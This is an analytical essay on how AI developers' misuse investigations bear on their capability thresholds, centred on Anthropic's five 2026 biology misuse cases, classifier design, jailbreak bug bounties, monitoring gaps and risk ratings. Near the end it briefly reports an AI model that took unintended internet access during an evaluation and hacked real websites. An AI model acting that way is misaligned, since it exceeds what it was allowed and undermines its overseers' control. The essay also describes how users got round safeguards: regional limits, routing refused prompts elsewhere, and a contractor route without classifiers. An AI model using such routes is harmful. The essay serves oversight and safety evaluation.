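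OpenAI can use the framework rewrite it announced in August 2026 to connect these records to its thresholds. The changes it described at the time were mostly about controlling its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) emphasised monitoring, alignment and containment during training. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the new monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs.

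OpenAI was still using its cyber thresholds from April 2025 when it released Astra in September. It is unclear to outsiders how the staff responsible for those thresholds are now organised. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. A new framework could specify who compares the investigators' findings with the thresholds and which findings would make OpenAI reconsider a model's rating.

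## Anthropic's five biology investigations of 2026

Biology should be the easiest area in which to compare misuse findings with capability thresholds, because Anthropic has both. It set the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, and its September 2026 misuse report describes five cases of research that could have supported biological weapons development. As far as Anthropic knows, no other company had published such evidence about its own platform.

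Anthropic treats the five cases as a supplement to its evaluations. A test can show that a model is capable of dangerous work, but not that anyone would use the model to make a weapon. The cases show what help the users, who were working scientists, wanted and, in some cases, what they got. They don't quite show that anyone would use the model to make a weapon either, since Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists meant harm.

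### The five cases

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on the chikungunya virus, and Claude gave no help with the application. Investigators looked further because the application presented the researchers as civilians, while the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. They banned the accounts linked to the platform, but its operator returned within days. The research also continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results.

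The same month, Anthropic found a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, or help someone create one. The researcher's plan was at a very early stage, although their group probably had samples of the virus.

In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for another user, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The application was about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox and mpox viruses. The research aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic gives no date for this case, but its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 came out on 24 July and the misuse report covers activity up to August, so Claude probably drafted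 the application in those few weeks.

The last two cases concern poisons, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher, with state support, built a catalogue of venom components and a system for designing new variants. The goal was new painkillers and other medicines, but some of the compounds could also paralyse. Another researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep the progress reports vague about which toxins these were.

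| Case | What drew attention | Classifier | Model | Help from Claude, as Anthropic judged it | Stated ground for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | A blocked request, then the military institute | Blocked the requests about the grant | Not named | No estimate | None specific to the case |
| Bird flu | Work on a virus with pandemic potential | Blocks such work on stronger models, but not on the two the researcher used | Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 | Limited, mostly clerical | None specific to the case |
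| Orthopoxvirus | A grant application for a state-associated laboratory | Did not block it | Opus 5 | No estimate | None specific to the case |
| Venom | State-supported work on compounds that might heal or paralyse | Let most of it through | Not named | No estimate | Evading the regional limits |
| Toxin | Deliberately vague reports to a national programme | Let most of it through | Not named | No estimate | Breach of the Supported Regions Policy |

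Anthropic explains what triggered the investigation only for the chikungunya case. For the others, the table lists what worried the company about the work.

### Why the classifier let three of the cases through

Anthropic built its classifier to keep novices away from information that would help them make known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. This aim is close to the definition of CB-1, which covers people with basic technical training. The users in the orthopoxvirus, venom and toxin cases were trained scientists, and much of the venom and toxin work was about new compounds. Anthropic says the classifier let that work through "by design".

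The scope made sense for the models Anthropic first applied it to. Anthropic had evaluated Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and found them well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. If a model can't help an expert much, there is little risk in letting it answer the expert's questions. Anthropic no longer gives assurance that its current models are well below that level.

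A wider classifier would give the same score to a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher who sent the same text, so any setting would stop both or neither. Anthropic likewise concludes that the text of highly technical work rarely reveals the user's intent. An openly stated wish to do harm is easy to catch, but it mostly identifies unsophisticated people.

Anthropic has nonetheless put a much wider filter on some models. Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, blocked a broad range of dual-use biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut those blocks by about 85 percent in August 2026 because too many of them had stopped harmless work. Anthropic kept the restrictions on dual-use virology and toxicology. All five cases fall within those fields, so Fable 5 would probably have refused at least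 some of the work that the narrower classifier allowed.

A count of biology blocks on Fable 5 would have collapsed in August even if every user had gone on asking the same questions.

Opus 5, the model in the orthopoxvirus case, didn't have the stricter safeguards, which already looked odd when the model was released in July. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi noted that it seemed slightly better at virology than Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and asked why Fable needed the stricter classifiers if Opus 5 did not. The orthopoxvirus case makes his question harder to dismiss, though it doesn't settle it, because a user with access to a high-containment laboratory got a full research proposal from Opus 5.

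Anthropic prefers to check the user as well as the text. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that organisations whose biology research triggers the safeguards on the newest Opus model can apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program. Verification gives a developer information that a classifier lacks, but it isn't a complete solution. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. These researchers would have passed an interview about their intentions by answering honestly, so the developer would have had to check the institution, which is much harder.

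### What a count of bans or blocks would show

Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases in May 2026 because their users' locations breached its regional rules. This was a sensible ground, since such a breach is easy to establish without judging the purpose of the research. But as a result, anyone who sorts the bans by reason will not find these cases under biology.

Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts (an invented number) in a month for breaking its regional rules, and the venom and toxin accounts are among them. A table of bans by reason would show 10,000 under "unsupported region" and none under "biological weapons". A reader would conclude there were no biology concerns that month, although investigators had spent time on two.

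Moving the two accounts to the "biological weapons" row would create the opposite error, because it would imply that two people had tried to make biological weapons, which nobody has established. Recording the rule the user broke separately from the risk the investigator saw would avoid both errors. The toxin account would then have "unsupported region" as the rule and something like "expert dual-use work, intent unknown" as the risk.

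The number of classifier hits would mislead in a different way, because it is almost inversely related to how much help users received. The chikungunya application produced hits, but the classifier blocked the requests, so the user got no help with the application itself. The classifier blocked nothing in the orthopoxvirus case, and the user got a finished draft from one of Anthropic's strongest models. An assessor who ranked the cases by hits would put chikungunya at the top and orthopoxvirus at the bottom, the reverse of their positions when ranked by how much of the application Claude wrote.

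As with the cyber accounts, neither count shows how many people were involved. The orthopoxvirus account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and the operator in the chikungunya case returned under new identities.

### How much Claude helped

Anthropic gives a judgement of uplift for only one of the five cases. After examining the bird flu conversations in detail, it estimated that Claude had provided "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". It called the uplift limited and substantially lower than a more capable model would have given.

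The word "clerical" fits tidying a data file better than coming up with a study and designing it, which is a senior scientist's work. Anthropic may mean that Claude's contributions to the design were routine, which would be plausible for Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest models. Anthropic also supports the estimate by pointing out that neither model can perform expert-level biology tasks. That is reasonable, but it makes the estimate less useful as a check on the evaluations, because the estimate then relies partly on what the company already believed about the models.

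According to Anthropic, the researcher used those models because its classifiers block this kind of work on the stronger ones. If so, the safeguards reduced the uplift without a ban. But a researcher might also choose a small model because it is cheap or familiar, so a record of failed attempts on the stronger models would be good evidence for Anthropic's explanation.

In the orthopoxvirus case, Anthropic reports what Claude wrote but not how much difference it made, which could have been small or large. Suppose the scientist would have spent three weeks on the application without Claude, and the project takes three years. If Claude only sped up the writing, it shortened the project by about 2 percent. If Claude supplied a central hypothesis that the group could not have thought of, the project might not exist without it.

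The second possibility is the one that matters for CB-2, the threshold for replacing rare experts. CB-1 is little use here, because Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having reached it and because it doesn't describe trained virologists. The users in all five cases are much closer to the well-resourced teams CB-2 describes.

Being closer to that threat model doesn't mean Claude came close to the threshold, because a team with virologists and a high-containment laboratory already has much of the rare talent. To find out whether Claude replaced any of that talent, Anthropic could ask outside virologists to grade the application blind, alongside applications by specialists and by ordinary researchers in the field. If the graders placed Claude's hypothesis with those of the specialists, that would be real evidence about CB-2. If they found it competent but obvious, the case would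 mostly show that Claude saved the team time.

Such a comparison wouldn't depend on the scientist's intentions. Any researcher who gets expert-level ideas from a model, honest or not, shows that the model can supply them.

In the chikungunya case, the counterfactual was a competitor's AI model with looser safeguards, because the platform's operator arranged to send it the prompts that Claude would refuse. Compared with that model, even a very capable Claude might add little, and blocking Claude might prevent little. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic didn't name the competitor's model or say whether it answered the prompts.

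### The 30-day sweep

Anthropic chose the five cases, as it did the cyber cases in the same report, so they don't show how common such work is. A separate search gives a somewhat better indication. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

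The search started from who the users were rather than what they had asked, so it could find work that no classifier had flagged. It also counted research efforts, a better unit than accounts.

Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't say how many of the 35 were worrying. If "most" means more than half, at least 18 were ordinary, and up to 17, nearly 50 percent, could have had dual-use potential. The search also covered only users whom Anthropic could connect to such an institution, so it would have missed those who hid the connection well.

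Even this cautious finding became less accurate as others repeated it. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity", although most of them were harmless. Anthropic's wording makes this mistake easy, because it mentions the search directly after a sentence about the range of potentially concerning activity on its platform. The subtitle of Gounder's otherwise careful article also wrongly credits Anthropic with blocking "five concerning chats", when the classifier let through most of the venom and toxin work and the entire orthopoxvirus application.

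### What the researchers intended

Anthropic concludes from the cases that state actors of concern are associated with significant dual-use research and routinely bypass its access controls to use Claude for it, often knowing that the work is dual use. It does not take the cases as evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

Two former American officials who read Anthropic's report before publication drew stronger conclusions. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for biological defence programmes, called the findings examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former head of the CDC, the American public health agency, saw real-world evidence for the concern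 that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building pathogens.

The published facts don't support Weber's description. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more careful even about the chikungunya project, the most suspicious of the five: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." He still found it concerning that a military institution was doing such work.

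Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, doubts that even this means much. He told Gounder that all the pathogens in the report occur naturally in parts of the world and threaten public health there, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. Armies also study infectious diseases for ordinary reasons, as the American military does to protect its troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, he would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme.

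The main dispute is over why the scientists hid their locations. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but says scientists may also just want the best tools for their careers. An unnamed expert in AI and biosecurity similarly told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the help that their American and European colleagues already get.

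The regional rules make this objection strong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 scientists in an unsupported country use Claude and five of them work for a weapons programme. All 1,000 have to get round the regional limits to use the service, so learning that a scientist did so doesn't change the 0.5 percent chance that he works on weapons.

Other signs can be stronger evidence. Suppose half of the weapons researchers ask Claude to keep their reports vague, and only 5 percent of the ordinary scientists do. Because the request is ten times as common among the weapons researchers, it raises the chance that a user is one of them from 0.5 percent to about 5 percent. That is a good reason to look more closely at the toxin case, but about 19 out of 20 people who make the request would still be innocent, perhaps hiding unpublished results from competitors.

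Anthropic can reply that it doesn't need to prove intent to close an account. It told the New York Times that it had erred on the side of caution because missing a real attempt could have severe consequences. This is a convincing argument for a ban, since a wrongly banned scientist loses a useful tool while a missed weapons programme might kill many people, but it doesn't make the cases better evidence that anyone is building a weapon.

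### What outsiders can check

Readers have to take Anthropic's word for all of this. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who complained that the company was publishing more claims that "cannot be verified" and that the media were repeating them without asking meaningful questions. Combs also mentions accusations that AI companies spread panic to show off how powerful their models are.

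The complaint about verification is correct. The report doesn't give names, countries or agents, so outsiders can't look up the laboratory or ask the scientists for their side. Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, but that doesn't mean they reviewed the conversations behind it. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since the cases support the trusted access programmes it already runs.

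The suspicion that Anthropic invented or inflated the cases is weaker. A company trying to advertise a frighteningly capable model would be unlikely to describe the model's help as clerical, or to admit that its classifier let through most of the work in three of the five cases. Anthropic also has a sound reason for withholding the names, because public suspicion of working on biological weapons could endanger an innocent scientist. It could ask outside specialists to read the conversations in confidence and publish their own judgement of Claude's help, which would answer much of the complaint without exposing anyone.

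Outsiders can already test the safeguards. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes 542 biology prompts that experts wrote and sorted by risk. The middle tier covers potentially risky research that SecureBio thinks models should help only verified researchers with. The work in the five cases would fall roughly in this tier. Between 6 October and 5 November, SecureBio ran the prompts repeatedly on models from ten developers. Most results stayed flat, but in early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless prompts to about 57 percent. Such tests can reveal unannounced changes to safeguards, but they can't confirm anything about a particular user.

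Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and reporting them publicly. The bad news, he wrote on LinkedIn, was that both steps were voluntary. No American law required Anthropic to run the classifier or write the report, so a company that found similar research on its platform could say nothing.

### The cases and Anthropic's CB-2 judgements

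Anthropic made two public judgements about CB-2 in the same month as the misuse report. Neither appears to rest on the five cases.

On 1 September, nine days before the report, Anthropic released its latest model as Fable 5.1 and, with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. Anthropic had known about at least four of the five cases since May. The system card's chapter on chemical and biological risk has headings for human-run and automated evaluations, but none for observed misuse.

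On 22 September, Anthropic made the same judgement about Claude Opus 5.5. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model bases the judgement on evaluations in which Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 also still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1 and that limit its ability to stand in for scarce human experts. The summary doesn't mention the five cases, although Anthropic had published them twelve days earlier.

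Most of the cases are weak evidence about a new model. For example, what Sonnet 4 did for a bird flu researcher is almost irrelevant to a model several generations later.

The orthopoxvirus case is harder to dismiss. Opus 5.5 is an upgrade to Opus 5, so it can presumably do at least as well as Opus 5 did for that user. Anthropic also has a record of Opus 5 doing the kind of work CB-2 concerns, for someone with a real project. According to thezvi, Anthropic had attributed Opus 5's lower rating partly to its tendency to check its own work unproductively and misjudge the scope of a task. An assessor could read the conversation to see whether those weaknesses hindered the user. If a working scientist still got a sound proposal in an hour, the weaknesses may matter less in practice than in the tests.

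Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biology protections of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which Opus 5 had lacked. The summary doesn't give the orthopoxvirus case as a reason, and Anthropic may have made the change because of the model's test results. But the misuse report states that the company used its findings from the five cases to improve the safeguards on its frontier models. It makes no such claim about the company's capability thresholds. Anthropic also updated the CB-2 threshold before its August risk report, so an assessor who wanted to use these cases would first have to decide which version of the threshold to apply.

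## What Anthropic's risk reports take from deployment data

Anthropic could combine misuse findings and capability tests in its Risk Reports. Its system cards concentrate on what a new model can do, whereas a Risk Report also covers the safeguards and rates the remaining risk. Anthropic published the first report in February 2026 and the second in August. For known chemical and biological weapons, it used deployment data mainly to judge how well its safeguards worked. In August, it retroactively raised its rating of the February risk because a safeguard had failed, although it had found no clear case of misuse.

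### What happened to the thresholds

Risk Reports are part of version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the August report, describes the original idea behind such policies as a set of "if-then commitments" that a developer made in advance.

Version 3 still has thresholds, but its industry-wide recommendations pair each one with a standard that the developer's safety argument should meet. A developer whose model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, should make a strong argument that neither its products nor theft of the model would make individual users or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects that this will probably require restricting what the model does, or quickly detecting and acting on Usage Policy violations. The developer also needs a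 strong argument that jailbreaks can't reliably defeat these measures. Enforcement data could therefore count as evidence under the policy if it showed how quickly the company catches violators.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time. He thinks it depends on trust in the company.

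Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its models, including those it uses only internally. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain how that model changes the analysis. It rates both marginal risk, the risk its models add to that from other developers' models, and absolute risk, the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Marginal risk uses a baseline closer to a real attacker's alternatives than most thresholds do, because an attacker without Anthropic's models can use another developer's.

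The February risk ratings depended on more than whether models had reached a capability threshold. Anthropic thought its strongest models might have reached the threshold for known weapons, but it rated that risk "very low but not negligible" because of the safeguards. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, couldn't yet help a well-resourced team make novel weapons, but it rated that risk higher, as low with substantial uncertainty.

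Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons as its models improved. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, but by August it covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic concluded that its models may give these attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new definition. The models might have met the earlier definition.

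thezvi considers replacement of rare experts a reasonable main scenario, but worries about looking only at that one. He now expects a leading developer to change or ignore a threshold if its model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects the developer to act as if a clearly dangerous model had crossed the threshold, even if it technically hadn't. If he is right, an assessor can't learn much from the threshold alone and has to look at the evidence behind the risk rating.

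### The capability evidence in February

Anthropic protects its models at one of two levels, ASL-2 or ASL-3 (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). The weaker models, under ASL-2, rely mainly on training to refuse harmful requests and on the Usage Policy. ASL-3 models also have classifiers that block dangerous biology content in real time. To explain which models need the stronger protection, Anthropic compared the best results from each group.

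| Test | Models under ASL-3 | Models under ASL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (controls scored 25%) | 63% (Opus 4) | 42% (Sonnet 4) |
| Red teaming by biosecurity experts | Substantially more risk in parts of the process, but critical errors remained (Opus 4) | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm (Sonnet 4) |
| Two long virology tasks (threshold 0.8) | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) and 0.912 (Opus 4.6) | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) and 0.635 (Sonnet 4) |
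| Virology questions with images (experts scored 22.1%) | 48.3% (Opus 4.6) | 39.7% (Sonnet 3.7) |
| Four LAB-Bench tasks | Above the human baseline on all four | Below it on all four, but close on three |

The planning trial was the only one of these tests to measure uplift. Participants had two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, while the other participants could use both the internet and Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

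With Claude Opus 4, participants scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times the control group's 25 percent. Anthropic's threshold for stronger protections was 2.8 times, which corresponds to a score of 70 percent. But the reported margin on the Opus 4 score was 13 points either way, so the true score could have been from 50 to 76 percent, or about 2.0 to 3.0 times the control score, even before allowing for uncertainty in the control score. So the trial couldn't establish whether Opus 4 was above or below the threshold. Anthropic put the model under ASL-3 anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for those protections.

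The 63 percent is a grade, not a chance of success. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so perhaps none would have worked. To use the result in a formula for extra successful attacks, someone would have to estimate how a better but still flawed plan changes the chance of making a weapon.

The trial was also out of date by February, because Anthropic had run it on Opus 4 rather than Opus 4.6. Anthropic already protected any model as capable as Opus 4 under ASL-3, so it reserved this expensive test for weaker models whose level of protection was in doubt. That is a sensible way to assign safeguards, but it left the most capable model in the report without an uplift trial. In April, Anthropic included two uplift trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model.

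Anthropic said in February that it was hard to infer from strong test results how much a model would help a real attacker over several months. It didn't know how skilled such attackers would be, and experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't easily learn from text. The tests also used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work. Misuse investigations might reduce the uncertainty about attackers' skill, but the capability evidence includes no data from customers.

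### What Anthropic took from deployment

Anthropic used deployment data in the part of its February report about safeguards. It assumed that a non-expert would need months to make a biological weapon and would ask dozens of questions along the way. Such a person would therefore need what Anthropic calls a "highly effective universal jailbreak", one that works on many related questions and still produces accurate, detailed answers. A jailbreak that works only briefly, or makes the answers worse, would help much less. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone, and said it would then have less confidence in its safeguards.

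Anthropic ran a bug bounty that offered approved outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The hackers tried to get useful answers to eight harmful biology questions that the classifiers should block. An average of more than 100 hackers a month had been active since May 2025. The bounty tested deployed safeguards, but its results are not a record of misuse because the hackers worked on special accounts with Anthropic's permission.

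Anthropic also paid outside firms to search public and hidden parts of the web for jailbreaks, black markets that sell them, and leaked API keys. The firms had found no universal jailbreak that worked against the upgraded classifiers. Anthropic conceded that, for private forums and markets, this could mean either that no such jailbreaks existed or that the firms hadn't gained access to the places where people traded them.

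These results were better than Anthropic had predicted. It had expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. In February it knew of none that had been available in at least the previous six months.

Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks that hackers and other outside testers reported privately, but they "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It didn't say how many days the fixes took. Suppose testers found six universal jailbreaks in nine months and Anthropic took 20 days to fix each one (these numbers are invented). If the repair periods didn't overlap, at least one jailbreak would have worked on 120 of about 270 days, even though none was public. The risk would then depend on whether an attacker had also found one, which neither the bug bounty nor a search of public websites can show.

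Anthropic also counted the people it had exempted from the classifiers. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt users, and a few hundred others were exempt. Users of Claude Gov, a product for people with American security clearances on isolated government networks, could also work without the classifiers. Anthropic considered it unlikely but not implausible that an attacker would gain access through someone with an exemption.

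Anthropic cited no counts of bans or classifier hits, and no investigated account, to support its rating for known weapons in the public text, which has several redactions. It did cite Righetti's bioterrorism model when it wrote that AI could materially increase the likelihood of an attack. But it didn't estimate the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate how many successful attacks "very low but not negligible" represents.

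### Why offline monitoring became less important

Offline monitoring, the slower and more thorough check that runs after a conversation, was the part of Anthropic's original plan most likely to show what customers were doing. In May 2025 Anthropic suggested that offline monitoring could identify jailbreaks in actual use or measure how often people discovered new ones. By February 2026 Anthropic had given it less emphasis, explaining that "we haven't found it to be actionable enough to prioritize".

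Anthropic didn't explain further. Perhaps the monitoring mostly flagged harmless biology, or found problems that the bug bounty had already revealed. A safeguards team with limited time might reasonably prefer a hacker's report with a working jailbreak to fix over many doubtful flags.

But a risk assessor can use monitoring results that give the safeguards team nothing to repair. Suppose offline monitoring checks a million conversations and finds no successful jailbreak. If the assessor knows what share of jailbreaks the monitor usually catches, the result limits how common they can be. Without offline monitoring, the assessor has to rely on what paid hackers find and what strangers post online. Offline monitoring also gives Anthropic a good way to estimate *d*, the share of misuse that it detects, because a second, more accurate check can show what the first one missed.

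The gap matters most for jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves. Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would find a highly effective jailbreak alone or buy one secretly, partly because its testers had found so few. That evidence is relevant, but it comes from people who had agreed to report what they found.

Anthropic still examined some past conversations. Its investigators read some customers' messages for the biology cases that the company described in September. Anthropic also evidently finds automated offline monitoring of internal use helpful for assessing misaligned models, since the August Risk Report includes a detailed appendix on it as part of that assessment.

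### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap in its evidence. Contractors help train and test its models by talking to them and comparing their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block dangerous biology content didn't protect any of this traffic. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

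The cause was a setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of hits, so reviewers never received them. The transcripts survived, but nobody could find the dangerous ones without searching the raw text.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". Anthropic added in a footnote that, before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. A red-teaming role would have given them the access they needed.

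The February report had not counted these contractors. There were about five times as many of them as the 10,000 exemptions for the life sciences company, the largest commercial group Anthropic had listed. Anthropic had written that it would treat any period when its output classifiers were down and harmful questions got answers as somewhat worse than one when a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such periods to be rare, but the classifiers had been off for the contractors every day for eleven months.

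In February, Anthropic described a routine check in which it sent identical test prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content on all of them. But Anthropic now admits that its February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

Anthropic learned of a separate failure in April through a tip from outside the company. A few contractors had obtained an API key and used models for work that nobody had assigned. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview without blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data. The quick response is reassuring, but Anthropic's own monitoring hadn't flagged the problem.

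### What the 1,197 flags can show

After learning of the gap, Anthropic prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to examine every message people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The Next Web reports that the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff reportedly read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No reading reported |
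| Other deliberate red teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in what they read, only a handful of conversations that might have been dual use. Anthropic therefore thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It also notes that most of the conversations were short, which would make them less useful to someone who needed months of help.

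The 1,197 figure counts transcripts and the 133 million figure counts exchanges, and one transcript can contain many exchanges. Dividing the first by the second gives nine per million, which is not the share of transcripts flagged, let alone a misuse rate. If transcripts averaged ten exchanges, there would be 13.3 million transcripts, and the share flagged would be 90 per million.

Changing the unit wouldn't make the figure a misuse rate either. About 95 percent of the flagged transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams or from people asking dangerous questions as part of their jobs. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear case of misuse.

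But the misuse rate may not be zero, because Sonnet 5 may have missed some cases. If it catches half of all seriously harmful conversations (again an invented figure), it had a 50 percent chance of missing a single one. If there were five, and its chances of catching each were independent, it had only about a 3 percent chance of missing them all. So the scan is better evidence against widespread misuse than against a single dangerous person. A careful attacker might also word all his questions innocently, in which case the chances wouldn't be independent.

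Anthropic could measure how much the scan misses by having experts write realistic harmful conversations, some deliberately indirect, and mix them into a sample of the transcripts. If Sonnet 5 flagged 45 of 50 planted conversations, the absence of clear misuse in the real data would be far more convincing than if it flagged 10.

The 378 red-teaming transcripts are a more specific weakness. Anthropic had identified a red-teaming job as a likely way for an attacker to gain access, and a reader may not be able to tell an attacker hired as a tester from the other testers, because their questions would look the same. Even if readers could always recognise an attacker, finding none in a random sample of 30 is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with as many as about 35 attacker transcripts among the 378. Background checks on the people behind these transcripts might be more useful than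 reading the rest.

The result also provides little evidence about the public. These contractors were mostly doing assigned work for pay, while customers use Claude for their own reasons, so even a perfectly accurate misuse rate for the contractors couldn't simply replace the missing rate for customers.

### Why the risk rating went up

Anthropic's August report raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low but not negligible" to "low". The original rating depended on the safeguards, and Anthropic's view of them had changed. The models' abilities hadn't changed, and Anthropic hadn't discovered an attack.

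Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 100 units if an attacker can use the models without safeguards and 2 units if he has to get past them. If he has a 1 percent chance of finding an unprotected route, the average risk is about 3 units. If the chance is really 5 percent, it is about 7 units. The risk more than doubles, although the models are no more capable and no more people are trying to misuse them.

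The contractor gap gave Anthropic two reasons to raise its estimate of that chance. One route had been unprotected for most of a year, and Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Closing the gap in April removed only the first problem. The scan couldn't remove the second because it showed what people had probably done on one system and didn't look for failures elsewhere.

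The fact that no attacker used a gap isn't good evidence that the gap was safe. Anthropic would expect to find no attacker among 50,000 contractors even if its screening did nothing, because very few people in the world are trying to make biological weapons. Righetti estimates roughly 0.03 attempts a year per million science graduates, which works out to about one attempt every 670 years for 50,000 graduates. The true rate among contractors could be much higher, since attackers might seek out these jobs, but it would still probably be too low for a scan that finds no attackers to prove much.

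Anthropic had repeated its old rating for known weapons in the Mythos Preview system card on 7 April and judged its safeguards sufficient. It closed the contractor gap that same month. The uplift trials and other tests in the system card could not have exposed the gap, because they tested models rather than the settings on a contractor platform.

### Outside reviews

Outside reviewers of the Risk Reports have not independently checked the biology ratings. METR (2026) reviewed only the February report's section on automated research and development. It published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the public report. A reviewer of the biology section might have asked which groups of users had no classifiers, but one who saw only the draft wouldn't have found the contractors mentioned there.

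*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an outside blogger's reading (2026), lists two risk areas whose ratings rose, known weapons and misaligned models, though neither rose above low. The blogger called the known-weapons change a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Most news coverage had focused on misaligned models. The Next Web considered the contractor gap the most serious disclosure in the document.

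thezvi was more positive about the report as a whole. He had expected at least some mistakes this bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all. But he doubts that the company would notice every serious failure. In a separate episode, Anthropic had run an evaluation in which its AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. It found out only when a problem at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. That is a strong reason to distrust an argument that relies on the absence of known incidents.

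Anthropic also gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review the company's assessment of misaligned models. After 24 minutes, Claude described the assessment as largely faithful but one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the criticism. This is better than no review, but Claude noted the conflict of interest in having a Claude model judge Anthropic's account of Claude models.

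Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of a Risk Report. It didn't request one in August, and thezvi thinks it should next time. A reviewer with access to the contractor transcripts could test how much the scan had missed and read more of the red-teaming conversations. The reviewer could also check whether other groups were using the models without classifiers, which would be more relevant to the rating than another count of flags.

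## The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

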